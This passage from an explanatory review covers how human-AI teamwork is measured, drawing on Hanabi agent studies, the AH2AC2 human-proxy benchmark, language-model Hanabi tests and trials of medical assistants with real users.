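Participant 20 scored twice as many points with the Other-Play agent as with SmartBot but still strongly preferred SmartBot. These are selected cases, and the largest score difference in the study, 57 points, was in SmartBot's favour. But the cases show that scoring well with a partner is not enough to make someone like that partner.

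Across all games, people's ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28). Their ratings of the agent's own play had no significant correlation with the score. People may have judged the agent by particular moves or credited themselves with the good results. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that performance and preference "are actually two separate problems".

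The study compared only two agents, so it couldn't show why players preferred one. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent differed in how they were built, which conventions they used and what mistakes they made, and any of these could explain the preference.

### Eight agents and 241 people

The second study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), compared more agents to look for the cause. The researchers first measured how well each of eight agents played with a copy of itself and with other programs, as well as features of its behaviour, such as how varied its actions were. Then 241 people played with the agents, and the researchers checked which measurements were associated with good ratings.

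Each participant played two blocks of four games. Participants rated teamwork on a scale from 0 to 35 and could press a button whenever the agent made a move they found questionable. Unlike a rating at the end of a game, the button links a complaint to a particular move.

One of the eight agents, RandomBot, chose its moves at random. The table shows how strongly three kinds of score correlated with the teamwork rating, with and without RandomBot. A correlation of 1 means that the score and the rating rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

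| Score | All eight agents | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Self-play score | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Cross-play score with other methods | 0.370 | 0.047 |

With all eight agents included, the self-play score looks like the best of the three predictors, which seems to contradict much of the evidence from other tests. Without RandomBot, the self-play score is a worse predictor than the score with people, and the cross-play score predicts almost nothing.

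### How one random player changes the result

An agent that moves at random scores very badly with everyone, and people rate it badly too. It is therefore far below the other agents on both measures, and one such point can create a correlation that doesn't exist among the rest. These invented numbers show how:

| Agent | Self-play score | Teamwork rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 |
| B | 20 | 22 |
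| C | 24 | 18 |
| D | 24 | 22 |
| Random agent | 0 | 5 |

Among the first four agents, the correlation is exactly zero, because the two that score 24 have the same ratings as the two that score 20. Adding just the random agent raises the correlation to 0.94.

Both correlations are correct. The higher one, which includes RandomBot, shows that people can tell a working partner from a useless one. A developer who wants to know which of several working agents people will like needs the lower one. The square of a correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a measure accounts for. For the self-play score, this share falls from 20 percent to 3 percent when RandomBot is left out.

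The lower figures are hard to interpret because trained Hanabi agents often score between 20 and 24 with their own copies, and a measure that varies so little can't correlate strongly with anything. The 0.168 therefore shows that differences in self-play score among fairly good agents do little to predict which one people will like, but it doesn't show that skill is unimportant to people.

Lucas and Allen had left open whether cross-play scores predict which partners people prefer. Among the seven agents that did not play at random, the scores hardly predicted preference. Lack of variation is a less convincing explanation for this result, since agents' cross-play scores differed widely in Lucas and Allen's tests.

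According to the abstract of the 2025 study, a team's score predicts people's preferences less well than other measures do, including the agent's ability to team with other AI. Cross-play with other methods predicts those preferences better than the score with people only if RandomBot is included (0.370 against 0.350). Without RandomBot, the score with people is clearly the better predictor (0.203 against 0.047).

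These correlations are also based on only eight self-play scores, one for each agent, or seven without RandomBot. The 241 participants make each agent's average rating more reliable, but they don't increase the number of agents compared. A different choice of agents could therefore change the result considerably.

### Moves that are bad under any convention

The 2025 study also counted "dominated" moves. In game theory, a move is dominated if another move does at least as well regardless of what the player can't see, and sometimes better. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth et al., 2026) describes dominated moves in Hanabi as those that lose a playable card or a life.

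Suppose a player knows that a card is a red 1, and the red stack already has a 1 on it. Playing the card loses the team a life, while discarding it earns a hint token. Unless the team already has all its hint tokens, the player has no good reason to play it.

Another example is discarding a card that the player knows is playable from the literal content of the hints. If the red stack is empty and a player has learned only that a card is red, it could be any red card. A partner who gave that hint to mean "play this" will be annoyed to see the card discarded, but the player may not share the convention. If the player has also learned that the card is a 1, it is certainly playable, and discarding it wastes a sure point.

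A dominated move, such as discarding a card the agent knows it could play, is a different problem from an unfamiliar convention, because a person can recognize the mistake without knowing the agent's conventions. Software can also find these moves by comparing the hints with the cards on the table, so a developer can count them in games between programs before any person takes part.

People gave lower ratings to agents that made more dominated moves, and Siu and colleagues found this measure more closely related to preferences than the team's final score was. RandomBot probably accounts for part of the relationship, because random play produces many dominated moves. The result fits a player's complaint in 2021 that hints were being thrown away. Siu and colleagues had already suggested a filter to stop learned agents from making obvious mistakes.

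A single dominated move may lower the score only slightly. Except for the 5s, every card has at least one other copy, which the team can often play later. But the person has used a turn and a hint token to give information the agent didn't use, and may hesitate to give such a hint again. This could explain why a move can damage trust more than it damages the score.

An agent that makes few dominated moves of this kind can still be a bad partner. One that gave only useless hints might never make such a move, but people wouldn't enjoy playing with it. If developers trained agents to avoid these moves, they would still need to test whether people liked playing with them.

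### A learned partner that people liked

Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning were among the best rated in the 2025 study. The 2021 result had suggested that people might dislike learned partners in general, since the Other-Play agent played best with strangers of all the learned agents known at the time. The 2025 result shows that an agent can learn the game without human examples and still be a popular partner.

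In Lucas and Allen's comparison, Off-Belief agents ranked last when paired with agents trained by other methods. A developer who relied on that result could have rejected one of the partners people liked best. People may have liked these agents because Off-Belief Learning builds on the literal meaning of hints, which a person can understand without knowing how the agent was trained, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

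The two studies had different kinds of players as well as different agents. About two thirds of the 2021 participants considered themselves experts. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their experience at 4 or higher, so most were novices. Experts in the 2021 study disliked the Other-Play agent much more than novices did. Off-Belief agents might therefore be less popular with experienced players, who expect a partner to read more into a hint than it literally says. Participants also had only a few games to learn an agent's habits, so the ratings mostly reflect first impressions.

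### What to ask people about a partner

The Lincoln Laboratory studies used their own ratings, so their results are hard to compare with those from other games or assistants. In April 2026, Attig and colleagues published two general questionnaires and tested them in three studies with 409 people.

People use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate what their partner was like during one task. The scale is based on eight qualities of a good partner in joint work, such as making intentions clear, being reliable and responding to guidance. People rate their agreement with statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent was able to incorporate information I shared" from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

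The Teaming Perception Scale measures whether the person felt that they and the agent were a team. It has three statements about the team (such as "The agent and I were a team"), three about the person's own contribution ("I supported the agent") and three about the partner's ("The agent supported me"). Both questionnaires have a version for human partners with nearly identical wording.

In the first study, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers, and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. In the second, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, which differed in how well they supported the person's goal. The third surveyed 133 electric-car drivers about a route planner. It used only the first questionnaire because a route planner barely acts as a teammate.

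The researchers first checked whether people's answers fitted the intended structure. The cooperativity statements mostly measured one thing, though the fit was poor for one chatbot version. The researchers dropped one of the 15 statements, about whether the agent noticed that it and the person had different approaches, because it didn't fit well with the others and people felt unsure how to answer it. Answers to the remaining 14 were very consistent with each other, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.90 in every group (the maximum is 1).

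The researchers then compared the results with those of other questionnaires. Perceived cooperativity correlated most strongly with how competent people thought the partner was, at 0.74 on average. It also correlated above 0.5 with warmth and usefulness, which the researchers had expected to be less closely related. People answered all the questionnaires in the same session, so their general impression of the partner may have influenced all their ratings.

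Finally, the researchers checked whether the questionnaires could tell the three Hanabi partners apart:

| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Feeling of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

On both questionnaires, participants' ratings of the learned agent differed clearly from their ratings of the other two partners. The difference between the person and the rule-based agent was small on the first questionnaire (p = 0.021) and not significant on the second as a whole. Before answering, participants learned whether their partner had been a person or a program, so that difference may partly reflect attitudes to programs. Such attitudes can't explain the large gap between the two agents, because participants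 knew that both were programs.

The learned agent was also easy to tell apart. It had learned Hanabi by playing with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner often play badly with others. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found that most Rainbow agents trained this way played well only with partners they had met in training. The low ratings are therefore weak evidence about better learned partners, such as Off-Belief agents. A harder test of the questionnaires would be to see if they can distinguish two agents that both play well with people.

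People rated their own contribution about the same with every partner, even when they thought the team had worked badly. These answers were much less consistent with each other in Hanabi, with a Cronbach's alpha of at most 0.50. Attig and colleagues suggest that people may tend to see themselves as cooperative. If so, asking people how much they helped is a poor way to find out whether they had stopped trying.

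### Is liking a partner part of cooperating well?

If cooperation means only getting a good joint result, how much people like their partner is a separate outcome. In the 2021 study, some people scored far higher with the agent they liked less. In the 2025 study, the team's score accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings when RandomBot was excluded. People playing Overcooked have also preferred one agent to another even when they delivered about as many soups with each.

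But a rating can reveal problems in a partnership that the score doesn't show, such as when a person reaches a good score only by working around the agent's strange moves.

Ratings can be wrong too. People may like a partner because it behaves in a familiar way, even if another partner would help them more. In the Overcooked study by Biswas and colleagues, people rated their partners' responsiveness slightly above neutral, although the agents had ignored most of their offers. Researchers who replaced the score with a rating would risk choosing agents that people like but that help them less.

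The strongest reason to count liking as part of cooperation is that people who dislike a capable partner may choose to work alone, and then they get no benefit from its skill. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had people play a round with an agent and then choose whether to play the next round with it or alone. How people perceived the agent predicted this choice better than objective performance did.

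An assistant that people dislike can help less than a less capable one they are willing to use. Suppose one assistant improves a task by 4 points but people use it only 30 percent of the time, while another improves it by 2 points and they use it 90 percent of the time. The first adds an average of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points per task, and the second adds 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

In the 2021 and 2026 Hanabi studies, participants had to play a fixed number of games with each partner. They could still stop giving useful hints, and some comments from 2021 suggest that people did stop trying. Over three games, this didn't produce a clear difference in score. Over months of shared work, distrust might reduce the score, or people might learn the agent's habits and come to like it. Attig and colleagues call for longer studies of how these perceptions develop, and for tests of whether their ratings relate to performance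 and errors.

Until such studies exist, developers have good reason to measure both the score and the preference, and to let people decline the agent's help where the task allows it. People may score well with an agent but prefer to work alone, or rate it highly but gain nothing from it. A single combined number would not show which of these problems the developer has to fix.

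## Hanabi with simulated human players

In 2025, Siu and colleagues needed 241 people to compare eight Hanabi agents, and anyone who improves one of those agents has to recruit people again to test it. Dizdarević and colleagues built the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2) to make such tests cheap and repeatable. It pairs agents with human proxies trained on a very large collection of human games. Earlier Hanabi researchers also built proxies, but they kept the programs and data private, so nobody else could repeat their tests.

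### How the proxies learned to play

The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They used behaviour cloning to train networks that predict a player's next move from everything that player has seen and done so far in the game.

The cloned policies imitated individual moves well but often lost games. When they played with copies of themselves, the two-player versions lost all their lives in 11 and 18 percent of games, and the three-player versions in 76 and 66 percent. One mistake can lead to a position that is rare in human games, so the clone has few examples to imitate.

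The researchers then continued the training with self-play, and added a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy, much as Bakhtin and colleagues had done in Diplomacy. Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = (1 − λ) L_game(θ) + λ D(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the proxy's network. L_game is the ordinary self-play loss, which training lowers to make the team score more points. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clone's move probabilities and the proxy's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it counts. The two-player proxies used 0.3 and 0.2, and the three-player proxies 0.1 and 0.15.

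The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in Diplomacy:

D(π_clone ‖ π_proxy) = Σₐ π_clone(a) log [π_clone(a) / π_proxy(a)]

The weights now come from the clone, so the penalty is largest when the proxy rarely makes a move that people often make. Suppose people hint red 90 percent of the time in some position and discard otherwise. A proxy that does the same has a divergence of 0. One that chooses evenly between the two moves has a divergence of 0.37, and one that hints red only 1 percent of the time has a divergence of 3.8.

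In a side experiment, the researchers trained several two-player programs from the same clone, varying only λ. The table shows how each program performed in 5,000 games with a copy of itself, and how often its top-ranked move matched the person's move in human games not used in training.

| λ | Perfect games | Games that scored 0 | Matches with people's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
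| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

With no penalty or a tiny one, self-play raised the program's score with its own copy well above the clone's 19.53, but the program did badly with the clone because it had replaced the human conventions it started from with its own. A very heavy penalty preserved the human moves but also some of the clone's tendency to lose.

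The finished two-player proxies average scores of 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves, and the three-player proxies average 20.88 and 21.21. All four lose less than 1 percent of these games.

### Protections against tuning to the test

The researchers keep the proxies on a server so that developers can't train an agent directly with them. After such training, a high score would show only that the agent had learned the habits of a few programs. A developer has to register an experiment in advance and receives a key for one run of 1,000 two-player games and 1,000 three-player games. The server sends the agent only what a player in its seat could see. The result goes onto a public leaderboard automatically, so a developer can't repeat the test and publish the best run.

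The researchers released only 3,079 of the human games: 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The small number makes the proxies harder to rebuild and encourages methods that need little human data. In an optional second task, agents predict people's moves in games that remain private.

These rules protect the proxies' networks but not their conventions. The people in the dataset follow the H-Group conventions, a set of strategies that players publish online and combine in different ways. A developer could build an agent around these conventions and do well in the Challenge, but the agent might play no better with people who have never read them.

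### How human are the proxies?

Dizdarević and colleagues compared the proxies with people on human games kept out of training. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63 percent of the time, and the three-player proxies' first choices matched it 43 and 44 percent of the time. Because Hanabi positions often allow several sensible moves, the researchers also checked the proxies' next choices. The person's move was among the top four in 95 percent of two-player positions and among the top six in 87 to 88 percent of three-player positions.

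The proxies also hint about as often as people do. In two-player games, people used 47 percent of their chances to hint, and the proxies used 45 and 48 percent. The proxies knew about as much as people did about the cards they played. But these averages don't measure what a hint means, because a program with a private code could hint just as often.

Finally, the proxies played with the cloned policies. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies as teammates, so the proxies had clearly kept its conventions. This is weak evidence about people, because the training penalised every departure from the clone and so made the proxies very unlikely to lose those conventions.

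The researchers also went through one game between proxies move by move and judged that 88 percent of the moves followed the H-Group conventions. Most errors came from applying the wrong convention, which they considered a very human mistake.

None of these checks involved people playing with the proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues call direct play with people "the ultimate validation" and leave it to future work. The AH2AC2 documentation accordingly describes the Challenge's aim as collaboration with "human-like" partners.

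The dataset also contains no game in which the team lost all its lives. The released two-player games average 23.37 points, while a separate collection from the same website averages 18.52. The proxies were therefore trained on little of what people do when a partnership is going badly, which is the situation a poor agent will create.

### A human convention that a clone lost

A program can match people on most moves and still miss a rare convention. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, looked for such losses with a measure called the convention gap. Whenever a player plays a card, software works out the probability of a mistake from the literal hints and the visible cards alone. Over many plays,

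convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

A large gap means players succeed more often than the literal hints can explain. It doesn't prove they share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint playable cards also produces a gap.

The gap was 26.2 percentage points for people on hanab.live and 27.6 for the games released with the Challenge. For agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which limits what an agent can infer from a partner's past moves, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5.

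People and the level 5 agents behaved similarly in common situations. They differed most in what H-Group players call a finesse, where a player responds to a hint about one card by playing a different one. For example, Ann gives a hint about Cat's red 3 while the red stack is at 1. Bob, who plays next, sees that the 3 can't be played yet, concludes that the red 2 must be in an agreed position in his own hand, and plays that card without a hint about it.

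In two-player games, a hint about one of a player's cards can also signal that another is playable. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases on hanab.live in which a person played an unhinted card right after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69.6 percent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 percent did. Level 5 agents almost never make such plays.

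These players seem to know the convention before they play together, rather than develop it with each other. Even pairs who were nearly strangers had a convention gap of 22.1 points. A proxy built from their games therefore represents someone who has learned this community's system, not a beginner or a family playing at home.

Fukushima and Puphal then trained their own clone on 1,700 of the released two-player games. It learned to play a card right after a colour hint about it, as people and level 5 agents do. When the hint concerned a different card, its convention gap was −5.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from −21.6 to 12.9, so it did no better than the literal content of the hints would predict. A clone of the level 5 agent, trained the same way, kept that agent's conventions.

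The Challenge's own proxies were trained on about 60 times as many games, so they may still use the finesse, but the study did not test them. If they don't, agents that never use it would look slightly better than they are. The effect on the average score is probably small, because plays that follow a hint about another card make up only about 4 percent of people's plays on hanab.live and 2 percent in the released games.

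### The two-player results

The partner in every row below is a human proxy. Agents marked "released" could use only the published games. The last two rows show what is possible with the full dataset. The prediction loss, which comes from the optional task, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the move a person actually made, so lower is better.

| Agent | Human games | Mean score | Median score | Prediction loss |
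|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a cloned human | Released | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| The proxies' own training method | Released | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| Cloned human | Released | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
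| Best response to a cloned human | Full | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |
| Proxies playing together | Full | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |

Off-Belief Learning came within two points of the proxies' own results without using any human games. People had also rated such agents highly, although the agents came last in Lucas and Allen's test with other programs. For these agents, results with partners built from human play matched people's ratings better than results with a varied set of programs did.

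Among the agents restricted to the released games or no human data, the cloned human was the best at predicting people's moves but by far the worst partner. An agent trained as a best response to such a clone predicted people's moves very badly but scored 19.41. A flawed imitation can therefore be a useful training partner even when it plays badly itself. The result also makes the proxies' accuracy at predicting people's moves weaker evidence that they are good stand-ins for people, since the agents that predicted well here were not the ones that partnered well.

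More human data helped a great deal. When trained with a partner cloned from the full dataset, the best response scored 22.59, almost as high as the proxies.

Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than its record with people in Overcooked would suggest. The researchers trained 36 agents by self-play and saved four versions of each, which gave the final agent 144 training partners. A few dozen partners may cover most of the ways to move around a kitchen in Overcooked, but Hanabi allows so many codes that 36 self-play runs are unlikely to include anything close to the H-Group conventions. However, the researchers trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent and one plain self-play agent, so luck may have affected both scores. The agents also had different kinds of network, so the ranking does not reflect training methods alone.

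### Why the means and medians differ

Other-Play had a median score of 19 but a mean of 13.91 because the team scored 0 in games where it lost all its lives. For example, an agent that scores 20 in seven games and 0 in three has a median of 20 and a mean of 14.

An agent like this works well with its partner in most games and fails completely in the rest. Plain self-play shows the same pattern with lower scores. Off-Belief Learning's mean is only one point below its median, so it can't have lost many games. The median describes a typical game, but someone choosing a partner also needs the mean, because the median would stay the same if the agent lost far fewer games.

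### DeepSeek-R1 and the written conventions

The Challenge included one language model, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 with no special training for Hanabi. It played with the human proxies. On each turn it received the rules, the current state of the game and the most recent moves. In half the tests it also received the H-Group conventions for beginners.

| DeepSeek-R1 with human proxies | Mean score | Median score |
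|---|---|---|
| Two players, no conventions | 5.43 | 0 |
| Two players, with conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
| Three players, no conventions | 14.38 | 18 |
| Three players, with conventions | 14.62 | 18 |

The written conventions nearly doubled the mean two-player score, but the median stayed at 0, so the team still lost at least half its games. The remaining games must have averaged about 20 points for the mean to reach 9.91, so the model could evidently play well with the proxies when the team did not lose.

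Each of these results comes from only 100 games. When about half the games score 0 and the rest about 20, the standard error of the mean score is about 1 point. The two-player gain from the conventions is therefore probably real, but the three-player difference of 0.24 is too small to distinguish from chance.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on the three-player leaderboard, but the method used to train the proxies scored 14.03 when limited to the released games, and the two scores are too close to say which is better. Off-Belief Learning was not included because no trained three-player version was available. In some of the Challenge's three-player games, the tested agent fills two of the three seats, so the scores partly measure how well it plays with a copy of itself as well as with human-like partners.

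The prompt may have hurt the model's performance. The published three-player version swaps two numbers in the rules, giving the team 3 hint tokens and 8 lives, though it later mentions three lives and correctly lists the remaining tokens each turn. The model also didn't receive the full game history, which the proxies use to choose their moves.

DeepSeek-R1 is the only language model on AH2AC2's initial leaderboard. Much more capable models have appeared since, so its scores from early 2025 don't measure what language models can do with human-like partners now.

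### Language models that play with their own copies

Other studies have tested many more models, mostly in teams of copies of the same model. *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) tested 14 models in five-player games. On its 100-point scale, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with 30.00, followed by GPT-4.1 with 28.56, equivalent to 7.5 and 7.1 out of Hanabi's 25 points.

The study also examined how well the players understood each other. The player giving a hint wrote down the reason for it, and the player receiving it wrote down what they thought it meant. Another language model then scored how well the two statements matched. Models with better matches also had higher game scores (correlation 0.76). Game scores correlated less strongly (0.58) with how well the hinting player predicted the other's interpretation. Liang and colleagues conclude that a collaborator mainly needs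 to read its partner's intentions correctly. But two copies of a model may agree about a hint because they share the same habits, so a high match doesn't show that either would understand a person.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from 2025 on the same decks in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, using games with two to five players. In each game, every seat again held a copy of the same model. The best reasoning models, such as o3 and Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Models without extended reasoning stayed below 10.

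The researchers varied how much information the models had to track themselves. One prompt gave them an up-to-date list of what each card could still be, which helped nearly all the reasoning models. Another required them to work this out themselves and keep notes from turn to turn. Scores then fell by about 1.2 points for o3 and 3.7 for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model's Hanabi score therefore partly measures memory and deduction, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstands its partner.

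Scores from these studies are hard to compare, as the results for DeepSeek-R1 show:

| Study | Players | Partner | If the team loses all its lives | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dizdarević and colleagues, no conventions | 2 | Human proxy | Scores 0 | 5.4 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues, with conventions | 2 | Human proxy | Scores 0 | 9.9 |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 2 | Copy | Keeps its points | 14.2 |
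| Liang and colleagues | 5 | Copies | Keeps its points | 7.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 4 to 9 points lower with a human-like partner than with a copy of itself, but we can't attribute the whole difference to the change of partner. The scoring rule alone could account for much of it, and the prompts differed too. *SPIN-Bench* reported only 6 points for the same model in two-player games, less than half of what Ramesh and colleagues found.

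The same team also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on ratings of possible moves. When it played with copies of itself, its average score rose by 7.5 points to about 12. In a number-guessing game that ten copies play together, its win rate rose from 61 to 73 percent. The team did not test whether the model had become a better partner for anyone other than its copies.

### Language models that play with other models

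In one experiment, Ramesh and colleagues put different models on the same team. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. When one Grok-3-mini joined a team of o4-mini players, the average was between the two. This is encouraging, because separately trained self-play agents often do much worse than that when paired with each other. But the result covers only one pair of models, and both may have learned ordinary Hanabi strategy from the same kind of human writing.

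Hayler and colleagues ran the cat-and-dog game with newer models. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" to mean the cat, so it coordinated well with its own copy, but it coordinated poorly with other models. Testing it only with copies would have hidden this problem. Language models did better in Hint–Guess, where players can use common sense to match features of the hints and cards. Pairs of models scored about as well in this game as people had in an earlier study, and reasoned in similar ways. No person or human proxy took part in these tests.

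Softmax's *Hanabi* is an ongoing league in which Claude plays all four seats and each entrant supplies the instructions for one of them, so an entrant's partners are copies of the same model with different instructions. The league ranks entrants by a rating, but all four players receive the same score in every game. Softmax recommends using the mean score instead, because ratings can't separate two strong players who always tie.

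In the small version of Hanabi that Hayler and colleagues used, models often wrongly treated every hinted card as one that should be played. That assumption is a human convention, the H-Group's "Good Touch Principle". It would often be right with the Challenge's proxies, which learned from people who follow the rule, and wrong with a person who had just learned to play.

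## Language-model assistants tested with their users

A Hanabi program trained by self-play has to invent its own signals, but a language model starts with human conventions because it learns from human text. When a user types that their phone has no signal, the model doesn't have to guess which of many codes they are using. The lamp game argument therefore limits what a competitive score proves about these models, but it does not show that they are poor partners, and researchers have to test them with users to find out whether they are.

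The user and the model still have different information. A patient knows where it hurts, while the model can list illnesses that cause such pain. They can exchange this information in English, but the patient has to mention the relevant facts, either unprompted or in answer to a question from the model.

### A competitive leaderboard for language models

Kaggle Game Arena is a public platform where AI models compete at strategic games. Google DeepMind launched it in 2025 with Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The ranking comes from more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

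Game Arena began with chess, which its makers chose to measure reasoning and strategic planning. In 2026 they added poker to test how models handle calculated risk, and Werewolf to test social deduction. When Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced the new games, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings.

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion. The models play in teams and entirely in natural language, so the game tests whether they can work out what others know from what they say, which an assistant also needs to do. But a werewolf wins by misleading other players, and all the players are models, as in most tests of language models in Diplomacy and Hanabi. The leaderboard can help a user find a model that reasons well, but it doesn't measure whether the model will ask which medicines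 the user takes before it recommends another.

### Two yardsticks for a person with an assistant

Let H be a person's score alone, M the model's score alone, and T their score together. Researchers use two yardsticks:

gain over the person = T − H

gain over the better of the two = T − max(H, M)

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls a positive result on the first "human augmentation" and a positive result on the second "human–AI synergy". The second is the same test that *Measuring the collaboration, not the agent* applies to losses. These invented figures show the percentage of questions answered correctly:

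| Person alone | Model alone | Together | Gain over the person | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 70 | +20 | −10 |
| 60 | 55 | 72 | +12 | +12 |
| 60 | 90 | 55 | −5 | −35 |

In the first row, the assistant helps, but the person would have done better still by copying its answers. Someone who has to do the task anyway and is deciding whether to use an assistant only needs to compare the person's results with and without it. Someone who could hand the whole task to the model needs to compare the assisted person's results with the model's own.

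The second yardstick assumes that the model could do the task alone, and often it can't. A model has no information about a patient's symptoms until the patient describes them. Researchers usually score the "model alone" by giving it a complete written description, which few users would provide. Even if a team scores lower than that, the assistant may still be the best help available to the user.

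*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Working together helped more when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person often made the result worse.

These experiments date from 2024 or earlier and gave people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed them and found that participants typically took part in a single session. It also found tentative evidence that synergy was higher in experiments where participants were told whether their answers had been right. People may need such feedback to learn when to rely on an AI and when to trust themselves.

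### A trial of medical self-assessment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

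The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares what the models did alone with what they told users:

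| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used a model named a relevant condition in at most 34.5 percent of cases, while the control group did so in 47 percent, according to the technology news site The Decoder. At most 44.2 percent of people using any of the three models chose the right action, which was not significantly different from the control group. The assistants therefore failed the first yardstick on both questions, although the control group had the internet, which makes it a harder comparison than people with no help.

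Models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversations with users than when they were given the full scenario, partly because users left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later.

Even more was lost between the models' messages and the users' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions users finally named, 38.7 percent were relevant, so users were barely better than chance at picking the relevant suggestions.

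The models also responded inconsistently. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between 95 percent for the models and 34.5 percent for their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was much smaller for the course of action, where everyone gave one answer and the models alone averaged 56.3 percent.

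Scores on standard exam questions did not predict these problems. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions that covered the same conditions as the scenarios and came from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its percentages are for models that much stronger ones have since replaced. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help users more or just widen the gap.

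### Newer medical studies

Other medical studies have had mixed results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. In one case, about a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3 percent of students with the model were right, compared with none of those without it.

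This is a clear success on the first yardstick. Medical students probably know which symptoms to mention and can judge the suggestions they get, unlike many of the people in the UK trial. The model could also help them more, since they could hardly solve some of the cases without it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) measured patient outcomes in 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinicians treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. About half of the clinicians had a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of their patients and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the model, but the 95 percent interval, 0.55 to 1.08, included no effect. Few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement.

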